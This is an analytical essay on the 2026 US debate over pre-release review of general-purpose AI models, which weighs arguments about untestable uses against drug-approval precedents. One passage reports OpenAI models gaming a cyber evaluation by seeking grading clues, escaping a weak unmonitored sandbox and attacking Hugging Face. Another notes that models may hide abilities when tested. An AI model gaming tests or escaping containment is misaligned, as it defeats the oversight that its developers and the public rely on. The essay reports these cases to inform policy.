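# Unforeseen Uses and the Independent Review of General-Purpose AI Models

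## The dispute over reviewing AI models before release

Pre-release review of an AI model is an examination of the model before customers or the public can use it. The examiner may be the company that built the model, an outside body or a government. The result may be only a published report, or it may be a decision to block the model's release. Medicines and aircraft routinely go through this kind of review. Whether AI models should too became a political dispute in the United States in 2026. One of the main arguments against it rests on the fact that the strongest models have no fixed purpose, so nobody can list in advance everything people will do with them.

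### Models without a fixed purpose

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of tasks, and its developer releases it without settling on one. Examples include Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. The developer trains a very large network on text, computer code and images, mostly by having it predict what comes next, and then trains it further to follow instructions. This training does not fix the model's final use. Users choose the task when they use the model, by describing it in ordinary words, so the same model may be asked to write a sonnet or check a contract.

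Other companies then build on the model by putting it inside their own products, connecting it to search engines or company databases, and running it as an agent, a program that carries out a chain of steps by itself. In *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (2026), Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a co-founder of the software company Databricks, asks how anyone could predict what a system might do with a tool that did not exist when a regulator certified it. A developer may therefore be unable to list its model's uses even after careful thought, because some of them depend on things that other people have yet to make.

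Much product-safety law avoids this difficulty by starting from an intended purpose, the use that a maker declares for a product. The maker of a blood-pressure pill declares that it treats high blood pressure, and the tests are based on that declaration. The maker of a general-purpose model cannot make a comparable declaration, or can make only one too broad to test against.

Developers have been surprised more than once by what their own products can do. OpenAI trained GPT-3, announced in 2020, to continue passages of text. Its researchers then found that it could write simple computer programs, which they had not specifically trained it to do. Programming has since become one of the main reasons people pay for AI models.

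The other case began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and made it markedly more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, and the company began withdrawing it three days later. The fault mattered more than it once would have because many people had begun asking ChatGPT for personal advice. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's admission that it had not seen so much of this a year earlier and that such use "wasn't a primary focus" at the time.

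A sceptic about testing can fairly cite that episode, since OpenAI's checks before launch did not stop the update. But OpenAI responded by announcing stricter checks, under which it would treat problems of personality and behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, as it already did with other safety risks.

### From published results to a licence

People who argue about "vetting" AI often mean different things by the word, and three terms help to distinguish them. Pre-deployment testing is testing a model before customers or the public can use it. Independent review is an examination of the model and the developer's evidence by a body the developer does not control. Authorisation is a decision to allow a product's release, often with conditions, by a body with the power to refuse. A company can test a model thoroughly without independent review, and an independent reviewer can examine it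 closely without having the power to block its release.

Under the least strict arrangement in use, a developer tests its own model and publishes the results, usually in a document called a system card that is released with the model. Readers learn what the developer chose to measure, and nobody outside the company has a say over the release date.

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models that companies voluntarily submit before release. OpenAI and Anthropic were already taking part when Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, according to Claims Journal's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report. Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, reports 40 pre-deployment evaluations by CAISI. Görgen adds that the agency deleted the details of the new agreements from its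 website within days of announcing them, so the public knows little about what the testers looked for.

In an outside audit, the auditor checks the developer against a stated standard and reports whether it complies. According to a summary by the consultancy EY, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, a federal bill, would require third-party audits for developers of the most advanced models, along with transparency reports, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. A compulsory audit differs from authorisation because a law can require a company to undergo an audit without making release depend on the result.

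Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a self-regulatory organisation for AI, an option between an audit and a licence. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, compares it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under federal oversight. The AI organisation's strength would depend on the powers it received, such as FINRA's power to expel a firm from the business. If it were just a group of developers with no sanctions, it would add little to publication.

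The strictest form of review is a licence that a government can refuse. A 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, quoted by the research group AI Now Institute, describes a government licence to deploy a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) widely, and perhaps even to develop one. The paper notes that air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking already require such permission. The same passage cites a poll from January 2022, before ChatGPT existed, in which 52 percent of respondents supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance, much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, recalls that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also asked the Senate for a federal licensing scheme in 2023. Lyons suspects that licences would benefit established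 firms by keeping newcomers out.

Approval regulation requires testing and lets a regulator block release based on the results. Most of its opponents still want some rules. Many prefer use-level regulation, which sets rules for what people do with a model, such as using it in lending or diagnosis, and post-market monitoring, which tracks how people use a product and what harm it does after release.

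These arrangements differ in practice in what happens after a bad test result. A developer that only has to publish its results faces criticism, while one that needs a licence cannot release the model. The objection that no test can prove a model safe is therefore strongest against a licence that requires such proof. It has little force against a duty to publish test results, which does not require the developer to prove anything.

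### The American dispute of May to July 2026

The dispute was set off in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that it would not yet release its model Mythos to the public. The company's own pre-deployment testing, which no law required, had shown, as Lyons recounts, that the model could find and exploit security flaws throughout the digital economy. Anthropic gave access only to a small group of firms, including Amazon and Google, so that they could strengthen their defences. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, called the heads of Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting about the model.

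On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the administration was studying an executive order on models that create such vulnerabilities. He said they should be released "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", and thought it "really quite likely" that the testing would extend to every AI company. It was unclear whether the testing would be compulsory. Two days later Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response*, a podcast on law and AI, discussed why the executive branch lacks clear authority to require vetting before release. An approval system like the FDA's for drugs would probably have needed an act of Congress.

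Critics immediately objected to the comparison with drugs. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay by opponents of AI licensing who had written against the idea in 2023, argued that "these aren't pills designed and tested for a specific use." Lyons and Stoica likewise argued that AI has too many possible uses for any tester to cover. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles responded to Hassett's remark with a public assurance that the president would empower innovators, not bureaucracy.

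The order that officials then drafted was very different from drug approval. Görgen, a Brazilian policy official who wrote about the leaked text, reports that submitting a model would have been voluntary. Developers could have given the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before launch, and the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence service, would have run classified evaluations. One clause expressly barred reading the order as creating a compulsory licence.

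Even so, President Trump called off the signing on 21 May, hours before the ceremony. He said that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*). Overnight he had heard from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, his former adviser on AI. Trump said that the order "could have been a blocker", although its text gave nobody the power to block a release. Sacks worried instead that voluntary reviews might one day become compulsory.

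Twelve days later Trump signed a nearly identical order. The main change shortened the period of government access from 90 days to 30 (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

The order itself, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deserves a close reading, because people on both sides have described it loosely. It gave a group of agencies 60 days to do two things:

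- They were to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. This is a capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do when pushed to its best performance. The director of the NSA decides which models pass the threshold and become "covered frontier models".
- They were to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help to choose the "trusted partners" who receive the model early.

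The 30 days end on the date the developer plans to release the model to those other partners, and the public may have to wait longer. The threshold determines which models the framework covers, not whether they can be released, and the order attaches no consequence to a worrying result. Section 3 also states that nothing in it authorises compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits.

The order provides for independent review by invitation, but not for authorisation. It also limits the testing to one family of abilities. The NSA can measure how well a model breaks into computers without imagining every use of the model, so the argument from endless uses has much less force against the scheme Trump signed than against Hassett's phrase "proven safe".

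Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, nonetheless saw the order as a fundamental change from a hands-off policy. Senator Bernie Sanders thought that it did "almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubted that it was really voluntary and wrote of a "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'". His suspicion soon gained some support. Within weeks the government had used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw its newest models, and Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, called the result "a licensing system in disguise".

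The administration continued to deny any such intention. "There will not be an FDA for AI," Sriram Krishnan, the White House's outgoing AI adviser, told the Financial Times on 3 July, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). Krishnan objected to a central agency that would require "a team of lawyers before you can get a model out". His concern was delay and red tape, and Trump's had been China. Neither man argued that a model has too many uses to test, so a legislator who finds a good answer to that argument will still have to answer theirs.

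The agencies finished the voluntary framework in August. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to give key documents about it to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement reached in September. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how well the framework handles the problem the critics raised.

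### Three questions for anyone judging the objection

Nobody can test every use of a general-purpose model, but Anthropic's staff did find a specific and serious danger in Mythos before its release. It therefore matters which kinds of testing are impossible and which are not.

Hassett spoke of proof as the requirement for authorisation, and the critics attacked that word. If regulators approve drugs and other products on less than proof, a lack of proof is not by itself a reason to have no regulator for AI.

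General-purpose models come with deep uncertainty, meaning that the probabilities of the possible outcomes, or even the outcomes themselves, are unknown. Lyons infers from this that a government certificate would give a false sense of security. The same uncertainty could instead lead someone to conclude that a model should stay off the market until its developer knows more.

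## Stating the objection so that it can be judged

People who object that a general-purpose model has too many uses to test may be making any of four arguments. These rest on different facts, and a legislator could accept one and reject another.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Endless uses | People can put the model to more uses than anyone can list. Testers can cover only the uses they think of. | No set of tests can show that the model is safe in every use. |
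| Context | Whether an output does harm depends on who uses it, for what purpose and with what safeguards. Someone who examines the model alone sees none of this. | Nobody can settle whether the model is safe by examining the model alone. |
| Transfer | A test result supports a prediction only if some theory links the test to later behaviour. Nobody has such a theory for today's AI models. | Good test results do not show that the model will behave well in real use. |
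| Unlisted harms | Testers have to know what harm they are looking for. Some harms from new models are unknown even to the developers. | A model that passes every test may still be dangerous in ways nobody checked. |

These conclusions are all about how much anybody can learn about a model in advance. To conclude from them that no outside body should hold up a release, an objector has to add a premise, and critics differ a good deal in what they add.

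### Endless uses and the cost of waiting

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, the essay that answered Hassett's comparison with drugs, says AI models have "an infinite number of perfectly safe and often very valuable uses". Lyons and Stoica reason similarly. People with quite different worries also accept the premise. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which analyses how AI might cause a civilisational disaster, concludes from that premise that evaluation must follow the actual deployment, which would mean more testing.

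The essay against an "FDA for AI" is mostly about delay. The FDA first approved the beta blocker propranolol in 1968, three years after Europeans could get it, and didn't approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. A typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to get from discovery to registration, while an AI model may be released and replaced within 10 to 15 months. These would be good reasons to worry about a licence even if the tests were perfect.

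In the Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026), Ross Marchand of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, a campaign group, objects only to the burden of review. Marchand argues that fearful regulators demand unnecessary tests to protect themselves, and cites the FDA's record on new medicines as evidence. Marchand does not argue that models are impossible to test. The argument may persuade a reader that review should be fast or narrow, but it does not address whether review works.

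The essay also concedes at the end that the government should support voluntary testing and rapid responses to concrete threats, and that it is reasonable for cybersecurity defenders to get new models early. Voluntary tests would be worth supporting only if they could find something, so the essay's objection is to compulsion and delay.

### Context

The best-known statement of the argument from context is *AI safety is not a model property*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024). Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that lures someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email itself is ordinary, and might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment. The harmful part is the attachment, which the model never receives, so a model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at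 all. The same is largely true of disinformation, since a propagandist can ask for an accurate summary of the news and add the misleading context afterwards.

In *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, the engineer Snover argues that safety comes from the program around the model. Even the cleverest model in the world can do no harm inside a program that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog".

Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim more carefully than many people who repeat it. They are writing mainly about misuse, and even there they allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They also deny that red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its failures, is useless. They think testers have been asking whether someone can misuse a model, when the answer is always yes, and should instead find out what it lets attackers do that they couldn't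 do before, early enough for others to prepare.

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) sets out the legal form of the argument and calls general-purpose AI a "poor regulatory target". The same model may write children's stories, where the concern is unsuitable material, or draft legal documents, where the concerns are invented facts and leaked client secrets. A rule for the model has to leave out everything that distinguishes these cases. It can rely only on technical details such as the computing power used in training, and a regulator can learn little from these about any particular harm. The paper criticises SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, on this ground. Before releasing a model, developers would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, without knowing how people and organisations would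 use it.

*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the 2024 essay, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. This seems right. Whether finding a software flaw helps or harms depends on who finds it, because defenders look for flaws too. But a tester does not need to know who will use a model to establish that it can find such flaws.

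### Transfer from tests to real use

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, compare AI testing with crash testing. Crash tests work because physicists understand crashes. The force on a car is its mass times its acceleration:

F = m × a

At a lower speed the car decelerates less sharply, so the force is smaller. A car that protects its passengers at 50 km/h will therefore protect them in the same kind of crash at any lower speed, so one test covers infinitely many speeds. Endless cases are a problem only when nobody knows whether the untested cases resemble the tested ones, which means the argument from endless uses depends on the argument about transfer.

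Deep learning, the method behind all the leading models, offers no such equation. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model picks up whatever patterns help it predict the data, and nobody can yet tell which patterns those are. The paper illustrates the danger with an imaginary talking toy. A regulator tests whether the toy refuses the dangerous requests in a list of safe and dangerous ones, and it passes. But by chance, every dangerous request on the list contains the word "help", and the toy has learned to refuse only requests with that word. It will still tell a child how to build a bomb if the child asks without using the word.

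Adding more tests may not solve this, because developers who keep adjusting a model until it passes may only be fitting it to the quirks of the tests. Mathematical proof is also impractical. Even verifying that a language model will always begin a sentence with a capital letter is an NP-complete problem, and nobody knows an efficient general method for solving such problems.

Wang and colleagues add that standard test questions often have little in common with what people do with these models, and that a model can behave quite differently after another company adapts it.

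Stanovsky and colleagues go too far when they write that nobody can be certain about deep learning "to any extent". If customers keep asking for similar things, a company can estimate how often its model will fail next month by checking a random sample of last month's requests, even without knowing why the model fails. The argument is much stronger where uses change or where an attacker is searching for failures. Its proponents still want regulation. They reject relying on penalties after the harm, and would require a human to oversee every high-risk use, however well the model scored.

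### Harms that nobody has listed

Lyons's warning about false security belongs here. But several of the people who press this premise hardest want more control over AI.

In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor answer the journalist Derek Thompson. By their account, Thompson thinks AI is abnormal even among general-purpose technologies because its own developers don't know its risks, and he concludes that governments must be able to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

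David Janků reaches a similar conclusion in the Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development*. Janků concedes almost everything a sceptic about testing could ask for:

- Dangerous abilities may appear only once a model is in use. Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened its users after release.
- Further training can strip out a model's safeguards, for as little as $200.
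- A sufficiently advanced model might recognise a test and hide what it can do.

Janků calls testing before deployment "necessary but not sufficient" and wants states to step in earlier, by deciding which systems are too risky to develop.

Since Lyons shares the premise and opposes such controls, their real disagreement is over what should happen by default while nobody knows.

### From "not everything" to "nothing"

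Not every use of a model can be tested, and some critics wrongly conclude from this that nothing useful can be tested. One bad result can refute the claim that a model is safe in every use, but a thousand good results cannot prove it. The gaps in testing therefore weaken a pass much more than a fail. A tester who finds no way to misuse a model may have missed something, but if they watch it break into a well-defended network, they know it can do so.

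Anthropic's tests of Mythos gave a definite result. According to the University of Maryland's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense*, the model found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities by itself, some in decades-old code.

To interpret a bad result, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend measuring marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people could already do with other tools. In 2024 they judged the marginal risk of openly released models to be low for the automated discovery of software flaws, but they were assessing much weaker models, and Mythos has made their judgement look dated. Their 2026 essay accepts that language models bring real improvements, but points out that older automated tools had long been better than unaided humans at finding flaws, and that defenders had learned to use them.

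People who know the limits of testing well tend to draw the milder conclusion. Fortune (2026) quotes Apostol Vassilev, who supervises AI security research at the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology, on why no finite set of safeguards can resist every hostile prompt. He infers that companies must keep looking for new attacks and updating their defences. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose licensing but think that voluntary evaluations before deployment, done well, could give defenders more time to prepare. They also list auditing among the measures that they and their opponents agree on.

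### From "incomplete" to "no outsiders"

Incomplete testing is not enough reason to keep outsiders from reviewing a model, though this is another common argument. Testing is incomplete whoever does it, so the argument also has to show that outsiders would do worse than the developer, or would do harm.

Critics have tried to show this. The fullest attempt is the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023), by the people who later wrote the essay against Hassett's proposal. They make four points:

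- The expertise needed to judge AI in transport or in policing already sits in dozens of agencies, and a single AI regulator would gain little by gathering it in one place.
- Established companies would help to write the regulator's rules and would use them against newcomers.
- Auditing an algorithm is subjective, because there is no correct way to rank privacy against accuracy or safety.
- Developers update their systems weekly or even daily, so many audits would be obsolete before anyone finished them.

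In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks a related question about proposals to test models inside AI companies: who would set the criteria, and who would decide that a model was safe enough?

Anyone designing a regulator should answer these points. But none of them depends on AI models having endless uses, and they are mostly objections to compulsory sign-off. The R Street Institute piece itself accepts that voluntary audits can be useful to AI companies, as they already are in finance and workplace safety.

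There is also a reason to prefer outsiders. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that a developer has little to gain from finding out how much its model could help a skilled attacker. If the model could help a great deal and the developer cannot prevent this, the company would be better off not knowing, because otherwise it has to admit that it is knowingly releasing a dangerous tool. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an OpenAI study of biological threats, which measured whether people could find more information with a language model than with the internet alone. It did not address the harder question of whether AI could help someone get a laboratory and materials.

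For this reason they want third parties to lead the red teaming, though they warn that outsiders have interests too. Until shortly before they wrote, much of the evidence on AI and biological weapons had come from groups funded by a few like-minded organisations. A second team with different interests is still likely to miss different things from the first, so outside review is more useful when each team's tests are incomplete.

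### The parity argument

Defenders of review can turn the objection round. If nobody can test the model, its developer cannot vouch for it either. Written out, the argument runs as follows:

1. If no test can show that a model is safe, the developer's own tests cannot show it.
2. A developer that releases a model has judged it safe enough to release.
3. Either the developer has no good grounds for that judgement, or it has grounds that fall short of proof.
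4. If it has none, the public has no reason to rely on the judgement. If it has some, an outsider can examine them.

The record supports the first step. Stanovsky and colleagues point out that models have kept giving harmful answers even though developers red-team them on a massive scale. In one of their examples, a ten-year-old asked a home assistant for a challenge, and it told the child to touch a live plug with a penny.

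Schneier and Lie (2026) conclude in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that a technology able to find thousands of exploitable flaws "should not be governed solely by the internal judgment of its creators".

An objector has three replies. One is to deny that developers vouch for anything. As Wang and colleagues note, nobody holds telephone makers liable for crimes that people organise by phone. On this view, companies may release what they like unless someone shows a good reason to stop them. This is consistent, but a developer who holds this view cannot also offer its own test results as reassurance. The leading developers also do not act as if they believe it. Anthropic, for example, kept Mythos from the public because of what its own tests had shown.

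Objectors can also reply that a developer knows far more about its model than any outside reviewer and can fix the faults it finds. That is true, but it is a good reason to give reviewers proper access and let them see the developer's evidence rather than keep them out.

The strongest reply is that an overcautious developer holds back its own model and loses business to a rival, while an overcautious regulator can hold back every developer's models. Even if the two are equally ignorant, that does not make them equally fit to make the final decision. The parity argument therefore justifies letting an outsider examine the evidence, but it cannot by itself justify giving that outsider a veto.

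### Regulating uses instead

Most objectors propose relying mainly on use-level regulation. The R Street Institute piece notes that the United States has never had a regulator for software or computers in general. It has agencies for cars, medicines and consumer products that can recall products that prove unsafe. Lorica takes the same position by default, and Stanovsky and colleagues also want rules for uses, with human oversight of the dangerous ones and warning labels on the rest.

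Rules for uses are also harder to dodge. Wang and colleagues give the example of European law, which put special controls on crops altered with recombinant DNA. Seed companies responded by turning to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may be no safer. Similarly, a rule that applies to models above a certain amount of computing power could cover a harmless climate model but miss a program that spreads misinformation using little computing power.

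#### A lending tool

Suppose a bank uses a model to help decide who gets a loan. The model has the narrow task of predicting whether an applicant will repay. The bank knows which past borrowers repaid, so a tester can hide some of those outcomes from the model and see how well it predicts them. The tester can also check whether the model treats some groups worse than others. The records are imperfect because they show repayment only for people the bank chose to lend to. Even so, the test has what Wang and colleagues look for in a sound evaluation: a clear target, a known range of inputs, and results that others can reproduce.

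American regulators were also applying existing rules on credit, housing and employment to automated decisions years before ChatGPT appeared. They can inspect the bank, and applicants can complain. This holds even if the bank built its tool on a general-purpose model, because the bank has supplied the purpose that the model lacked. The four arguments against testing are much weaker here, and a federal review of the underlying model would add little.

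*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a study of AI in policing, points out that an organisation building a narrow tool used to have to define its task, find suitable data and measure the results. An organisation that buys access to a general-purpose model can skip all three. Use-level rules therefore have to require work that builders once had to do anyway. Bank examiners can probably enforce such rules, but many smaller organisations have no equivalent supervisor.

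#### A model that can break into networks

Breaking into other people's computers is already a crime, so a use-level rule exists. But criminals don't seek an agency's approval beforehand, and prosecutors usually act after the damage is done.

Objectors answer that society should strengthen the targets. Narayanan and Kapoor call this resilience, and want public money spent on finding and fixing flaws in hospitals, schools and power grids before attackers find them. More recently, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) puts resilience at the centre of a broad set of defences. Better defences help whichever model an attacker uses, including one from a country that ignores American rules. They also take time to build, so these authors see some value in early evaluations.

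A harder case for use-level regulation emerged on 16 July 2026, when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed an intrusion into its systems. *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes the company's description of the attack as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". A few days later, OpenAI acknowledged that the attacker was a combination of its own models. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, called it the first cyberattack that AI had conceived, designed and carried out.

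*It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) explains how OpenAI's models came to attack Hugging Face. Researchers at OpenAI were testing the models on a set of cybersecurity challenges. The models looked for the answers online, and for clues about how the researchers would grade them, instead of solving the problems directly. The researchers had confined the models to a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment, but it was too weak, and nobody was monitoring them. With enough time and computing power, the models got out and attacked the company.

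These models had no customers, so a regulator who waited for a bank, hospital or other regulated business to use them would have had nothing to regulate. OpenAI had not released the models either, so a licence to release would also have come too late. The incident is evidence against relying on use-level rules alone, and it also weakens the case for putting all the scrutiny at the moment of release.

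Several proposals now cover models before their release. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors". The *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a December 2026 draft law from the campaign group the Future of Life Institute, would require independent testing before anyone uses or deploys such systems. According to Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, the duties that the EU's AI Act places on general-purpose models may already apply to some that their developers never release.

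Even Wang and colleagues, who make the most careful case for regulating uses, allow rules about the technology itself as a last resort, under three conditions: rules about uses must be impractical for the risk in question; the risk must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the benefits of the rule must exceed its costs. A model that can break into networks meets the first condition, unlike a lending tool, and after July 2026 it is hard to call the risk implausible. Whether a particular form of review meets the third condition depends on how long it takes and what it finds.

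## Deciding what standard of evidence authorisation requires

The evidence a review needs depends on the decision that follows it. A body that authorises a product needs enough evidence to choose well between allowing, restricting and refusing it. It would need to forecast every use only if it had to promise that no use would ever do harm.

Defenders of review can therefore accept what the critics say about endless uses and still reject their conclusion. In full, their reply runs:

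1. Authorisation answers a stated question, such as whether a drug treats a certain disease at an acceptable risk.
2. Evidence is sufficient when it answers that question to the standard the law sets.
3. Regulators of drugs and aircraft do not demand proof of safety in every use.
4. The impossibility of such proof for an AI model is therefore no bar to authorising one.

The history of drugs and aircraft supports the third step, but the fourth is less certain. Regulators in those fields can tolerate gaps in the evidence because other things make up for them, and AI may lack those things.

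### Approving a drug for some of its uses

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced AI models, describes how the S.E. Massengill Company sold a liquid medicine for strep throat in 1937 after checking only its flavour, appearance and smell. The medicine contained diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. In response, the US Congress passed a law the next year requiring companies to submit evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it. A basic toxicity test would have revealed the danger, whatever other conditions doctors might later have prescribed the medicine for.

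In 1962 Congress added a requirement that companies show a drug works, by "substantial evidence" from well-controlled investigations. As the pharmacologist Wardell (1979) explains in *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies?*, the FDA took the plural to mean at least two successful trials. This became a problem when a single trial at fourteen clinics showed that a new drug cut deaths from a form of brain inflammation from 70 percent to under 30 percent. A second trial would have meant giving some patients a placebo and letting them die. The FDA first said that one trial would do if three of its investigators each got significant results, and then waived even that, because the trial had only fifty patients. The amount of evidence the FDA required therefore depended partly on the harm that waiting for more would do.

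The FDA approves a drug for particular conditions, but doctors may prescribe it "off-label" for any other condition. *Informed Consent and Shared Decision-Making*, an article on what doctors should tell patients about the practice, quotes the Supreme Court's description of off-label prescribing as "an accepted and necessary corollary" of the FDA's mission, since the agency does not regulate the practice of medicine.

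Off-label prescribing is common. In *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*, Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006) used national data on what doctors prescribed in 2001 to sort the uses of 160 common drugs into three groups: approved by the FDA, off-label with strong scientific support, and off-label with little or no support. About 150 million uses, or 21 percent of the total, were off-label. For gabapentin, an anti-seizure drug, the share was 83 percent. Across the 160 drugs, 73 percent of off-label uses had little or no scientific support.

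Together those figures mean that about 15 percent of all use had neither FDA approval nor strong evidence behind it. The data are old, but *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending*, a 2025 paper, still cites the 2001 figure and notes that comprehensive measurements are scarce. The FDA's approval system leaves a large share of actual use unexamined, though weak evidence for a use does not mean that the use does harm.

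Defenders of AI review can say that the FDA has never had to list a drug's uses before approving it, while objectors can say that FDA approval covers much less than most patients suppose. Lyons feared the same would be true of a government certificate for AI.

The gap is more tolerable in medicine for two reasons. First, some of the evidence carries over from one use to the next. According to Tabarrok (2000), in *Assessing the FDA via the Anomaly of Off-Label Drug Prescribing*, a company that wants to add a use to a drug's label typically has to run new efficacy trials but not new safety trials. Second, a doctor decides whether to prescribe the drug and can lose their licence for prescribing it irresponsibly.

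The first of these has a rough counterpart in AI. If a model can break into computer networks, it brings that ability to every product that uses it, much as a drug brings its toxicity to every patient. Whether the model drafts sound contracts is more like whether a drug works, and a good result on contracts is little evidence that the model gives good medical advice. A regulator could examine the dangerous abilities once and leave the quality of the work to the rules for each use. The second has no counterpart when a company releases a chatbot to the public, because nobody with professional training decides who should use it for what.

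### Propranolol, and the cost of approving each use

Critics of the FDA have long cited the heart drug propranolol as evidence of deadly delay, but some of their dates are wrong. Tabarrok and Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, both put its first American approval in 1968. FDA data on the website DrugFuture give 13 November 1967 for Inderal, the brand name. Tabarrok also writes that the FDA waited until 1978 to approve the drug for high blood pressure and for angina, chest pain caused by poor blood supply to the heart. But the maker's Inderal advertisement (1976) lists angina as an indication and describes 1973 as the year when patients' prospects changed. Since companies could mention only approved uses on their labels, the FDA had almost certainly approved the drug for angina by 1976, and probably in 1973. The advertisement covers only angina, so it doesn't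 settle the date for high blood pressure.

Propranolol is a beta blocker and was approved in 1967, so the economics website Econlib is wrong that Americans had to wait until 1976 for any drug in that class. Correcting the dates shortens the gap between propranolol's first approval and its approval for angina from about ten years to about six, which is still long.

The FDA first approved propranolol in 1967, for irregular heartbeat. Doctors found that it also helped patients who had angina as well, and that it prevented migraines in those who had them. The FDA approved it for migraine in 1979, after years of off-label use. In 2000, Tabarrok reported that doctors were still prescribing it off-label for anxiety and an overactive thyroid. Nobody could have listed migraine as a use to test in 1967, but the FDA could still authorise the drug because it only had to decide whether to approve it for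 irregular heartbeat.

The small print of the 1976 advertisement shows that a product can be approved while questions about it remain open. The manufacturer states that nobody has established whether the drug is safe in pregnancy, that there is too little evidence to recommend a dose for children, and that further studies in angina patients are under way. It also prominently warns doctors that some patients who suddenly stopped taking the drug had worse angina or a heart attack. A licence for an AI model could likewise record what the testers examined, what they did not, and the model's known hazards.

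Propranolol also illustrates the harm that can come from making a company seek approval for each use. In November 1981 the FDA approved a newer beta blocker, timolol, for preventing second heart attacks, which the agency estimated would save 6,500 to 10,000 lives a year. Gieringer points out that there had been evidence for such an effect since 1974, and estimates that 45,000 to 70,000 people died because of the seven-year wait. Propranolol was in American pharmacies throughout, and doctors could legally have prescribed it to these patients. But Gieringer writes that they were usually reluctant to prescribe drugs for unapproved uses, and the maker could not put such a use on the label. Radley and colleagues' figures suggest that doctors were less reluctant by 2001.

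Econlib applies an estimate of at least 10,000 lives a year to beta blockers in general, but Wardell made that estimate for practolol, a beta blocker that Americans could not get. Gieringer's table of drug disasters lists practolol with about 1,000 casualties in Britain. Wardell knew that it was toxic but thought the risk well worth taking for patients who had already had one heart attack.

Gieringer also estimated that, across the whole system, delays in approval led to between 21,000 and 120,000 deaths a decade, while the FDA's extra caution prevented perhaps 5,000 to 10,000 casualties. He warns that the first range may be too high, because he assumed that every delay postpones all of a drug's later benefits. He compared the FDA with less strict regulators abroad, so his estimates are evidence that approval can be too slow or too demanding, but not much evidence about what would happen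 in a country with no approval at all.

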